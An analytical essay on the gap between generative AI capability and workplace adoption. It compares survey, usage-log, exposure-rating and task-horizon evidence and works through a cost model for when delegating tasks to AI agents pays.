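All the main figures fell in the newest wave of Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their job, down from 45.2% in the previous wave, and the share of all working hours spent using it fell from 6.3% to 5.3%. Recent waves have included about 3,500 workers each, so chance would normally move the adoption rate by less than 2.5 points between waves, or somewhat more after accounting for weighting. The drop of almost five points is therefore probably not due to chance alone.

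The apparent decline in use may still not be real. Gallup's August rates were higher than its February rates. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Neither comparison starts in May, so use could still have dipped over the summer, or the mix of people who answered the survey could have changed. AI use at large companies also seemed to be falling in a chart of Census data that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, but Willison's updated chart shows it rising steadily through 2026. Until there is another survey wave, it seems safest to say that people use generative AI in 5 or 6% of working hours.

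That range is slightly too low to compare with estimates of capability, because AI shortens the tasks it helps with. If a report used to take four hours and now takes one, the survey records one hour of AI use, although four hours' worth of work has moved to AI. Workers in the second quarter estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of total hours. Without AI, 100 hours of today's work would have taken 102.2 hours, and the part done with AI would have taken 8.5 hours instead of 6.3. So about 8% of work involved AI, measured by the time that work used to take.

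Most of the growth in AI-assisted work hours has come from new users. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the assisted share of hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, while the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing the first share by the second, as before, implies that users spent about 15% of their work time with AI at the start and 16% at the end. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users now rely on AI more heavily, but the increase is small. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that average weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work had stayed flat.

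That paper also comes closest to measuring $u$ task by task. The survey shows each worker the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for their occupation. Workers select the ones they perform, and those who use AI then mark which of these they regularly use it for. In over 80% of occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but only 2.8% of tasks have adoption rates above 50%, and none exceeds 70%.

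The highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, followed closely by preparing research reports. Nobody reported using AI to collect biological specimens from patients, as a medical assistant does when drawing blood. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". Many people who don't use AI for a task work alongside others who do, so the model's limitations can't be the only reason they don't use it.

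Even these task rates are higher than $u$, because they measure how many workers regularly use AI for a task, not how often they use it. If 60% of the people who write research reports use AI, but each uses it for only half of their reports, $u$ for that task is 0.3.

### Evidence from ChatGPT Enterprise

Usage logs don't rely on anyone's memory. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's records for customers who joined ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. Organizations buy and manage this version of ChatGPT centrally. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors. Software classified the messages, and no researcher read individual ones.

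The study draws on four overlapping datasets. The first tracks weekly messages, active users and output tokens for every organization in the study. The second covers 1,764 organizations with usable job titles and 17.4 million messages, measured six months after each organization adopted the product. The third is a subset of 973 organizations, with 8.7 million messages sorted into 60 kinds of task. The fourth links usage to the finances of 417 US public companies, and the study compares adopters with 11,784 public companies that have no matching account.

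The adopters are much larger than the other companies, with median revenue of about $2.3 billion compared with $210 million, and a median workforce of 2,934 compared with 424. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year. Adopters also tended to have invested more in research and in building up their organization beforehand.

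Larger companies are more likely to be counted as adopters, but those that adopt tend to have fewer active users and messages per employee. The comparison between adopters and other companies is somewhat imprecise, because a company without an account may use a rival product, or its staff may use their own accounts.

Use grew quickly after adoption. Total output tokens rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organizations that were already customers in June. Those organizations accounted for about half of the growth, because they added about three times the June total and all customers together added about six times.

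Growth sped up in early 2026 for organizations regardless of when they adopted AI. This suggests a cause that affected all customers, such as better models or a better product. If experience had been the main cause, later adopters should have sped up later.

This growth can be consistent with the flat hours per user in the Real-Time Population Survey, because tokens measure how much the model writes, while the survey measures how much time people spend using AI. If ChatGPT starts to give longer answers, or produces in a minute an analysis that used to take ten exchanges, tokens can rise while hours stay the same. The fourfold rise in tokens therefore shows that use deepened among ChatGPT Enterprise customers, which are unusually large firms that chose to pay, but it doesn't show that AI did four times as much of their work.

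AI use is spread across many roles. At the average organization, engineers and technical staff make up about 11% of weekly active users, and executives, founders and partners about 9%. Early-career workers and trainees make up only 7%, but each sends eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same organization. More than half of active users get help with documentation or technical writing in a given week. Many users also get help with legal and financial work, but this work accounts for relatively few messages, so a measure of $u$ based on message counts would understate how common it is.

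None of these shares is an adoption rate, because Chatterji and colleagues don't know how many people each organization employs in each role. Suppose a company has 400 active users, and 5% of them, or 20 people, work in marketing. If the marketing department has 25 people, 80% of them use ChatGPT, and nearly everyone who could benefit may already have started. If it has 200 people, only 10% use ChatGPT and the overhang is much larger, but the logs would be identical. For the public companies, the researchers do know total employment, so they can compare use per employee between larger and smaller firms, but they still don't know which jobs the non-users hold.

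### What logs and surveys leave out

An AI company's logs cover only its own product. The ChatGPT Enterprise data exclude rival systems, personal accounts and software that customers build on OpenAI's models. If a law firm moved half its ChatGPT work to Claude, its AI use would appear to halve in these data. The data also don't record what happens to the answers. A draft that someone deletes counts as much as one that goes to a client, so logs can overstate useful work.

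Logs also make it hard to tell which task a chat belongs to. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with studies of logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks. One study classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, yet only 2.4% of workers have occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer who asks for help with the wording of a contract is drafting legal documents, but the software that classifies the chat usually has no information about the user's job. The ten most common tasks account for between 46% and 61% of use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey. Estimates of $u$ from logs are therefore likely to be too high for a few generic tasks and too low for many specialized ones.

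Surveys include people who don't use AI, but they depend on what people notice and will admit. Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound because someone who accepts automatic writing suggestions may not think of that as using generative AI. Employees may also hide use that their employer hasn't approved, and a manager who answers for the whole firm may not know about it.

A rough comparison suggests that firms fail to report some use. Around the end of 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but firms that reported using AI accounted for only 32% of employment. Even if every worker at those firms had used it, nine points would remain unexplained. Some of this gap arises because the Census Bureau asks businesses about the past two weeks, while the worker survey sets no period and includes government employees. Unreported use by staff probably also contributes,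 but these figures can't show how much.

Any measure based on people's time can undercount the work that agents do. Suppose a programmer spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent, which then works for six hours. A survey would record ten minutes of active use, even if the agent did what used to be a day's work. An agent that starts automatically whenever an invoice arrives might have no user to survey. As companies hand over more work to agents, the share of hours that people spend with AI could stay flat or fall while $u$ rises. Logs record the agents' activity, but counts of active users or messages typed by people can leave out much of it.

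### Why official statistics say little about intensity

Government statistics could fill some of these gaps, but few measure quantity. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that official surveys typically record whether firms adopt AI, but not what kinds of AI services they use or what those services are worth. The Census question, for example, records only whether a firm uses AI, so a firm that answers yes in both 2025 and 2026 adds nothing to measured growth, even if it used AI for one newsletter in the first year and for all its accounts in the second.

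Even asking firms whether they use AI can give unclear results. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British government surveys, from 2023 and 2024. The share of firms using or testing AI was similar in both, at 20% and 19%. But the share saying AI did not apply to them fell from 60% to 51%, while the share that simply weren't using it rose from 20% to 30%. This distinction matters for estimating an overhang because a firm that considers AI irrelevant may be wrong about what models can do. The results also differ within some industries. In "other services", for example, the share using or testing AI was 20% in one survey and 15% in the other.

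Coyle and Poquiz think the best remedy would start with records of the AI services that firms buy. Statistical agencies usually group these with other software, and some AI comes inside products such as Microsoft 365 or Adobe Acrobat, where it has no separate price. They also want labor force surveys to ask which tasks people do, how much time they spend on them and which technologies they use. The survey answers would be more useful for estimating $u$, because it is hard to tell from spending which work AI does. Purchase records would also leave out people with free accounts, who made up about 96% of ChatGPT's weekly users in the 2025 figures the paper cites.

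## How large is the gap when capability and use are compared?

By one measure, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, but records of how people use Claude cover only 33% of it. The difference of 61 percentage points approximates the gross gap but doesn't measure it directly, because it compares ratings from 2023 with one company's usage in 2025 and counts work that Claude only assists with at half weight. A rougher subtraction for the whole economy gives a gap of about 22% of working time. Other estimates compare ordinary users with very heavy ones, without measuring what models can do. These comparisons give large ratios but don't show what share of work the gap covers.

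### Building observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, introduced observed exposure to measure how much of the work that models could speed up already shows automated use at work. They matched Claude usage from August and November 2025 to O\*NET tasks. The usage included work-related conversations and requests that customers' own software sends to Claude. Mouchel and colleagues write the resulting score for task $i$ as

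$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[n_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times m_i$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and

- $n_i$ is the number of work-related uses of Claude for the task,
- $\beta_i$ is the task's 2023 rating, which is at least 0.5 if a model could halve the time, alone or with added software, and
- $m_i$ is 1 if Claude does the task in a fully automated way, 0.5 if it only assists, and something in between for a mix.

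An occupation's observed exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by the share of working time $t_i$ that each task takes:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i t_i \, r_i}{\sum_i t_i}$$

Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate these time shares.

Models could do 60% of the job of the invented medical assistant from the first section. Suppose Claude's logs contain plenty of assisted record-keeping (30% of the job) and fully automated scheduling (20%), but no drug refills. Observed exposure is then 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.35, which leaves a gap of 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. The gross gap was 0.41, because people used AI for only half of the record-keeping and a fifth of the scheduling. Observed exposure doesn't reflect this partial use, because a task that passes the threshold counts as covered however many people still do it without AI.

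The threshold of a hundred uses is low enough that a few enthusiasts could reach it between them. It is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies roughly four million observations. The threshold can also miss real use, because Massenkoff and McCrory split the count when O\*NET lists several nearly identical tasks. If 150 uses were divided equally between two such tasks, both would be classed as uncovered.

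A conversation counts as use even if Claude did the task badly. In January 2026, Anthropic tried a different measure of coverage that weights each task by Claude's success rate and the task's importance in the job. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, so this adjustment matters most in jobs made up of long tasks. On this measure, Claude was proficient in large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design.

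### What the 61 points contain

Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical occupations have a theoretical exposure of 94% but an observed exposure of 33%. Theoretical exposure for office and administrative occupations is 90%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Observed exposure is zero for 30% of US workers, including cooks and bartenders, because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

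The 33% is easy to misread as the share of tasks for which people use Claude. If $T$ is the share of working time in covered tasks and $\bar m$ is the average weight for automation, then

$$0.33 = T \times \bar m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{0.33}{\bar m}$$

If all the use is automated, $\bar m$ is 1, people use Claude for tasks that make up 33% of the work, and the gap is 61 points. If all of it is assistance, $\bar m$ is 0.5, the share is 66%, and the gap is 28 points, without any difference in what people do or what models can do.

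The share is probably near the bottom of that range. In Anthropic's task scores, as Mouchel and colleagues describe them, 7.6% of tasks score above zero and the average score over all tasks is 0.067. The average weight among covered tasks is therefore 0.067/0.076, or about 0.88. If the average is similar for computer jobs, the 33% corresponds to about 37% of the work, and the half weight explains only about four percentage points of the gap.

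Even so, the two measures aren't directly comparable, because only observed exposure discounts assistance. If everyone in these jobs used Claude as an assistant on every task it could speed up, observed exposure would be 47%. A gap of 47 points would remain, even though these workers would already have the speed-up that theoretical exposure requires.

The 94% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic describes it as an average of the 2023 ratings, in which tasks that need added software count as half. For such an average to reach 94%, a model without added software would have to be able to speed up at least 88% of the work in these jobs, compared with about 14% of tasks across the economy. That seems high for a group that includes network administrators. The figure may instead give full weight to every task that raters considered feasible, with or without added software. In that case, part of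 the 61-point gap comes from tasks that workers could not speed up with a chatbot alone.

### Old ratings and a single provider

The capability ratings and the usage data are both out of date, which biases the estimated gap in opposite directions. The ratings predate today's agents, so they understate capability and therefore the gap. The usage data end in November 2025, before most of the growth in agents, so they understate use and overstate the gap. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns that the 2023 ratings become less suited to their current uses each year, and Massenkoff and McCrory themselves list updating them as a possible improvement.

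New ratings don't necessarily widen the gap. Average exposure across occupations is 29.7% in the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that they did not fit to Claude usage, compared with 34.5% under the 2023 ratings. The number of workers in highly exposed occupations rises or falls depending on how much credit is given for added software.

| Credit for tasks that need added software or image tools | Workers in occupations over half exposed, 2023 ratings | The same, 2026 ratings |
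|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The choice of rater also affects the estimate. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) had two Claude models rate how far people could delegate each O\*NET task to an AI agent. Its headline share was 35.3% with ratings from Sonnet and 51.4% with ratings from Haiku, a smaller model. This 16-point difference is about half as large as the observed exposure of computer jobs. Each model gave nearly the same ratings when asked again, so repeating the ratings with the same model wouldn't have revealed the difference.

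The usage figures subtracted from capability come only from Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the occupations behind Claude's conversations with those in the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment but 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. These differences partly reflect how useful AI is in each occupation, but prices, product launches and business contracts also affect who uses Claude.

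Leaving out a provider's logs affects a threshold measure more in some occupations than in others. If Anthropic added ChatGPT's logs to its own, a programming task that already has thousands of uses would still count once, and its score would change only if ChatGPT users automated it more or less than Claude users do. Adding the logs of a specialized legal product might move a legal task from uncovered to covered. Relying on a single provider therefore probably inflates the gap less for computer jobs than for law or medicine.

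Yin and Ogut recommend weighting usage to match the workforce, and separating what AI could do from whether workers adopt it and how much adopters use it. Reweighting corrects for the mix of occupations on the platform, but it can't correct for which of their tasks people bring to it, because no representative survey links time spent using AI to the same task categories.

### A rough figure for the whole economy

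The gap is simpler to calculate in working time. According to Mouchel and colleagues' unfitted ratings, on average about 30% of an occupation's working time goes to tasks that a 2026 agent could speed up by half or more, counting tasks that need added software at half weight. In the second quarter of 2026, about 8% of US work involved generative AI, measured by the time that work used to take. The difference is about 22 percentage points.

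The credit given for added software could change this figure a good deal. The seven raters put between 12% and 24% of tasks, depending on the model, in the classes that need extra software or image tools. Giving those tasks full credit would add roughly 6 to 12 points to the gap, and giving them no credit would subtract the same amount, so the gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 34 points.

The 30% has other weaknesses. It weights all occupations equally, whether they have a few thousand workers or millions. The models that did the rating are much smaller than the best current ones, and Mouchel and colleagues suspect that they therefore underestimate what larger models can do. Some of the 8% covers tasks that AI speeds up only slightly. The 30% excludes these tasks, so subtracting the full 8% from it makes the gap look smaller than it is.

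Despite these problems, 22 points is probably a better starting point than 61 for discussing the whole economy. The 61-point gap is for a small group of occupations with unusually high exposure, and the estimate of use behind the 22-point gap includes people who don't use AI and people who use a competitor's product.

### What workers think AI could do

In a survey linked to Claude usage from May and June 2026, Anthropic asked about 9,700 users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today. Averaged by occupation, this reported exposure was generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure, and it rose with both.

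That order partly follows from the definitions. AI can halve the time a task takes without being able to finish it alone, so theoretical exposure should be higher than reported exposure even if every rater and every worker is right. Reported exposure should be higher than observed exposure, because AI can do things that nobody asks it to. Respondents were asked what AI could do, not what they use it for, so Anthropic's conclusion that they use AI for more than its measure captures doesn't follow from their answers.

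The difference between reported and observed exposure is a more informative estimate of the overhang. It counts only work that AI could finish by itself, and the judgments come from people who know details that O\*NET's short descriptions omit.

These respondents are unusual, however. About 30% work in computer and mathematical occupations and 23% in management, and only 12% are women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. People who delegate more to Claude report higher exposure, either because they have learned what it can do or because those who already believed in it delegate more. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 points lower than those in their first year of work. Many of them said AI lacks the judgment and knowledge of context that their work requires.

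The answer scale could also inflate the results. Respondents chose one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic used the midpoint of each. If the bands were equally wide, a worker who thought AI could do nothing would be recorded as answering 10%. Reported exposure would then exceed observed exposure in every occupation where observed exposure is zero, even if all the workers there thought AI was useless to them.

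### Chat logs and tests on the same catalogue

An estimate would be more convincing if it measured use and tested ability on the same tasks. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) attempted this with public data in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*. They measured use with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people given free access. A language model classified 789,768 of the English conversations as work-related, and software then matched each one to up to three O\*NET tasks.

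Somerstep and colleagues found that only 0.4% of occupations in the WildChat data showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, whereas an earlier Anthropic study had estimated 4%. WildChat is smaller than Anthropic's dataset, so they had to change how many conversations a task needed to count as one where AI was used. The difference between the estimates may therefore come partly from this threshold and partly from who used each service.

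To measure capability, the researchers gave an agent built on Kimi-k2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, almost 5,000 workplace scenarios. The scenarios came from nine occupations common in the chat logs and required the agent to use several software tools in the right order. The agent averaged 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow, but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. Help from a simulated user improved workflow completion but made the tool calls less accurate.

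Somerstep and colleagues then compared capability, the share of scenarios in which the agent completed the workflow perfectly, with use, the share whose tasks appeared at least four times in the chat logs. Capability was higher overall. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because a perfect workflow score doesn't require every detail to be right. An agent could get a perfect score by opening the correct invoice, entering the wrong amount and sending it to the correct customer, which an accountant would not call a completed task.

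Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the scenarios and played both the user and the tools, which may have made the test easier for it. Some of the conversations were with GPT-3.5, so the test compares the use of old models with the ability of a newer one. But the test understates the gap in at least one way, because the available tools covered at most a third of the software products that O\*NET lists, so the agent could not attempt much of the work in these jobs.

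The design is still good because it doesn't depend on guesses about how much time AI would save. With recent conversations, stricter grading and a wider range of occupations, it could estimate the gap better than subtracting usage from ratings does.

### Ordinary users and frontier users

The other main approach takes people who use AI very heavily as the benchmark. By OpenAI's count, heavy subscribers use seven times as many reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out its answer, as the median subscriber. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many as the median subscriber.

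Heavier users ask harder questions and more of them. Per message, the ratios are almost three for the heavy subscriber and more than five for the employee, so the heavy subscriber sends a little over twice as many messages as the median subscriber, and the employee up to three times as many. Part of the employee's overall ratio of 15 may be a statistical effect, because it compares an average with a median. A few employees with very high usage could raise the average far above the typical employee's usage.

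Converting these ratios into a gap requires assuming that the frontier user uses the model's full capability. The median subscriber would then leave 1 − 1/7, or 86%, of that capability unused. With OpenAI's staff as the benchmark, the unused share would be 93%, even though the median subscriber's use is the same in both calculations.

The calculation also assumes that useful work rises in proportion to tokens. If it rose with the square root of tokens instead, a heavy subscriber using seven times as many tokens as the median subscriber would get about 2.6 times as much useful work, and the median subscriber's shortfall would be 62%. Nobody has measured the actual relationship, which surely differs between tasks.

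Anthropic's usage data suggest that the number of tokens a task uses is only loosely connected to its value. Work-related conversations with Claude generally use more tokens when they match better-paid occupations. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

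Differences in people's work could produce large ratios by themselves. Building an app with Claude uses more than three times the tokens of the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth. Building an app therefore takes at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation, which is as large as the ratio between OpenAI's staff and its median subscriber. A subscriber who builds apps and one who wants explanations may both be using the model for everything that would help them.

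*OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology site heise online, raises the same objection to another of OpenAI's figures. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used its data analysis tool, which OpenAI presents as unused capability. The article points out that these people may have no data to analyze. It also notes that OpenAI would benefit most if everyone followed its advice to use AI more. OpenAI's report promotes a program that sells the company's services to governments.

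OpenAI's commercial motive may have affected which numbers it chose, though it doesn't make them wrong. As evidence that deeper use is more useful, the report cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features also reported saving more time. People whose jobs suit AI would probably report both, so the survey can't show what would happen if a typical user started using AI as much as a heavy user does.

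Comparisons between countries have similar problems. OpenAI found that subscribers in leading countries use three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam ranked highest. It acknowledges that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who subscribe there may be unusually keen. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well those countries as a whole use AI.

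The comparison does show that access alone can't explain the differences, because the heavy subscriber and the median one pay for the same plan with the same models. To find out how much of the difference is overhang, researchers would need to compare people who have the same job and do the same kinds of tasks, and measure the work they finish instead of the tokens they consume.

### How the AI companies use their own models

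AI companies face few of the usual barriers to adopting AI. Their staff know the models well, have plenty of computing power and work mostly on computers. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September.

If the task is writing code, $u$ at Anthropic is close to its maximum, but Claude's share of the code can differ from its share of the work. Suppose engineers still write 100 lines a day by hand and Claude adds 900. Claude's share is then 90%, although it has replaced none of their work. According to the filing, the daily code contributed per engineer was also over 45 times its 2024 level, which means that much of Claude's code must be in addition to what engineers would have written without it. Some of it is probably useful work that nobody would have had time for before, and some is probably code that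 nobody needed. Engineers also have to direct and review all of Claude's code, and the 90% doesn't include that work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

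The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. If they handed over half of all their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23% of the total. Researchers presumably also keep the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, so 46% is probably too high for the work as a whole. It is better evidence of what agents can do in a real workplace than of how much of the work they do.

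These numbers apply best to software teams at other companies. Code is text, programmers can find many mistakes by running it, and anyone can buy similar coding agents. A bank's programmers may have older systems and stricter rules about data, but their work is much the same, so the difference between their use of AI and Anthropic's is reasonable evidence of an overhang. Some of the difference isn't overhang, because staff at AI companies can also use models that the public can't buy.

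Outside software, the evidence is much weaker. An agent's success at checking training runs did not predict its success at inference code well, even within one company and with the same people giving instructions. It would predict success with insurance claims or nursing notes even less well. Few employers could match OpenAI's spending. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen puts the highest daily bills at $23,000. AI companies pay far less than list price for their own models, so they can afford uses that would not be worth the price to a customer.

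### The estimates side by side

The estimates use different units, so they can't be averaged into one figure.

| Source | What it compares | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | 2023 ratings minus Claude use in 2025, for computer and mathematical jobs | 61 points | Too large because of old usage data and the half weight for assistance; too small because of old ratings and a low threshold |
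| Ratings from Mouchel and colleagues, hours from Bick and colleagues | Working time in tasks AI could speed up minus work that involves AI, all occupations | About 22 points, or 10 to 34 depending on the credit for added software | Too small if the raters were overcautious |
| Anthropic's survey | Tasks that workers think AI could do alone minus Claude use | Generally above zero | Too large, because keen users answered and the answer bands are wide |
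| Somerstep and colleagues | Success in simulated work minus tasks seen in chat logs, nine occupations | Above zero overall | Probably too large, because of old conversations and lenient scoring |
| OpenAI, subscribers | Reasoning tokens at the 95th percentile against the median | 7 times | Too large if heavy users have different work; too small if they also miss much of what models can do |
| OpenAI, its own staff | Average employee's reasoning tokens against the median subscriber's | 15 times | Too large, because of different work and an average set against a median |
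| AI companies' own work | No subtraction; their use serves as a benchmark for other firms | Over 90% of code at Anthropic; 46% of delegated research tasks at OpenAI | Too high a benchmark for most firms, especially outside software |

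## How much of the unused capability would be worth using?

Only part of the roughly 22-point gap in working time would be worth closing with today's models. Nobody has measured that part, the net gap, for the whole economy. Its size depends on how reliable the models are, how much harm undetected errors do, and what it takes to check the models' work and fit them into a particular office. Researchers have some evidence on each factor, mostly from software development.

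### When delegation pays

Suppose a task costs $H$ when a person does it. An office could instead pay $A$ for a model's attempt and $K$ for somebody to check the result. The model succeeds with probability $p$, and after a failure a person redoes the whole task. Delegating then costs $A + K + (1-p)H$ on average, which is less than $H$ when

$$p > \frac{A+K}{H}$$

If $H$ is $100, $A$ is $5 and $K$ is $30, the threshold is 35%. So a model that fails more than half the time can still be worth using, because each failure wastes only $35.

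This assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses a share $m$ of failures, and each missed failure costs $L$, delegation pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{H-A-K}{(1-m)H + mL}$$

If a tenth of failures are missed and each missed failure costs $2,000, the threshold for the same model and task is 1 − 65/290, or about 78%.

The office could save money by checking less, but then more failures get through.

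| Checking | $K$ | Failures missed | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item, perfectly | $30 | None | 35% |
| Every item | $30 | 10% | 78% |
| A tenth of items | $3 | 91% | 95% |
| None | $0 | All | 95% |

For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, the average cost per task is $64 with every item checked and $205 with no checks. Skipping the checks is cheaper only when the model succeeds more than about 98% of the time. Utah's refill program is moving down this table, starting from a point where $K$ may be close to $H$ because a doctor reviews every request.

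The rule is too strict in one respect, because failed work often has some value. If a flawed draft halves the time a person needs to finish, and the checker catches every flaw, delegation costs $5 + $30 + $50 = $85 even if the model never succeeds. But if a tenth of the flawed drafts go out unnoticed, the average cost rises to $280.

Clearing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a large gain. If the success rate is 80% and checks miss a tenth of failures, delegating costs $93 and saves $7. Such a task still counts in full toward the net gap.

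### How reliability falls as tasks get longer

Models clear these thresholds more easily on short tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it would succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the model is usually several times faster.

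METR has each model attempt over a hundred tasks six times, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where a larger $k$ means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then $h/4^{1/k}$.

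| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The first row comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and the second from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The third is METR's initial estimate from February 2026. METR then corrected an error in its method, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

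By the February estimate, an office that needs a 35% success rate could give Opus 4.6 tasks that take a person two working days, while one that needs 78% could only give it tasks that take up to a little over an hour. The stricter standard excludes most long projects, but none of the short tasks that fill much of an ordinary working day.

In the example, unchecked work would need a 95% success rate, and nobody has a good measurement of the horizon at that rate. METR doesn't report horizons at very high success rates because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extrapolating from the fitted curve gives a 95% horizon of about three minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

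The newest models do far better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is 4 to 14 times shorter, as in the table, the 80% horizon would be about 3 to 10 hours. At that pace of doubling, it would reach a working week in 7 to 14 months.

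These numbers are rough, partly because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the older horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although doubling times changed by less than 10%. The ratio between the two horizons is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. If an 80% horizon falls in that range, a small change in reliability can change the horizon a lot.

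### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who set the human completion times had no more background than the models did. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, rather than one that would take two hours for someone who already knows the project.

In October, agents completed 46% of OpenAI's own research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate for the longer tasks was 13% in March. Fitting METR's curve to the two October rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

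Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons for real work as nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for comparable models, extrapolated from METR's results, are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that difference may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general benchmark index into horizons.

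Some real tasks may also be impossible for any agent, an objection that Naam lists. If 15% of assignments at every length depend on a file the agent can't open, its success rate can't exceed 85% at any length, and its 80% horizon will be very short even if it is highly reliable on the rest. The agent's usefulness to an office depends on whether somebody can tell in advance which tasks it will fail.

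METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office that learned to recognize the tasks GPT-5 always succeeds on could delegate them with few checks, even though the average success rate is only about half. Experience with a model can therefore raise $v$ even if the model doesn't change.

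OpenAI's researchers delegate long tasks despite the low success rates, which makes sense if they can check the results easily. A 46% success rate is above the 35% threshold in the example but far below the 78% threshold. An insurance office that can't easily tell a wrong payment from a right one would need a much better agent.

### Fixed costs and the bakery problem

The rule so far leaves out the cost of setting up. If an office pays $F$ to connect a model to its systems and test it, and then uses it for $n$ tasks, setup adds $F/n$ to the cost of each task. Suppose $F$ is $10,000 and the model succeeds 80% of the time. With perfect checking, the model saves $45 per task and covers the setup cost after 223 tasks. If checks miss a tenth of failures, it saves only $7 per task and takes about 1,430 tasks to cover the setup cost.

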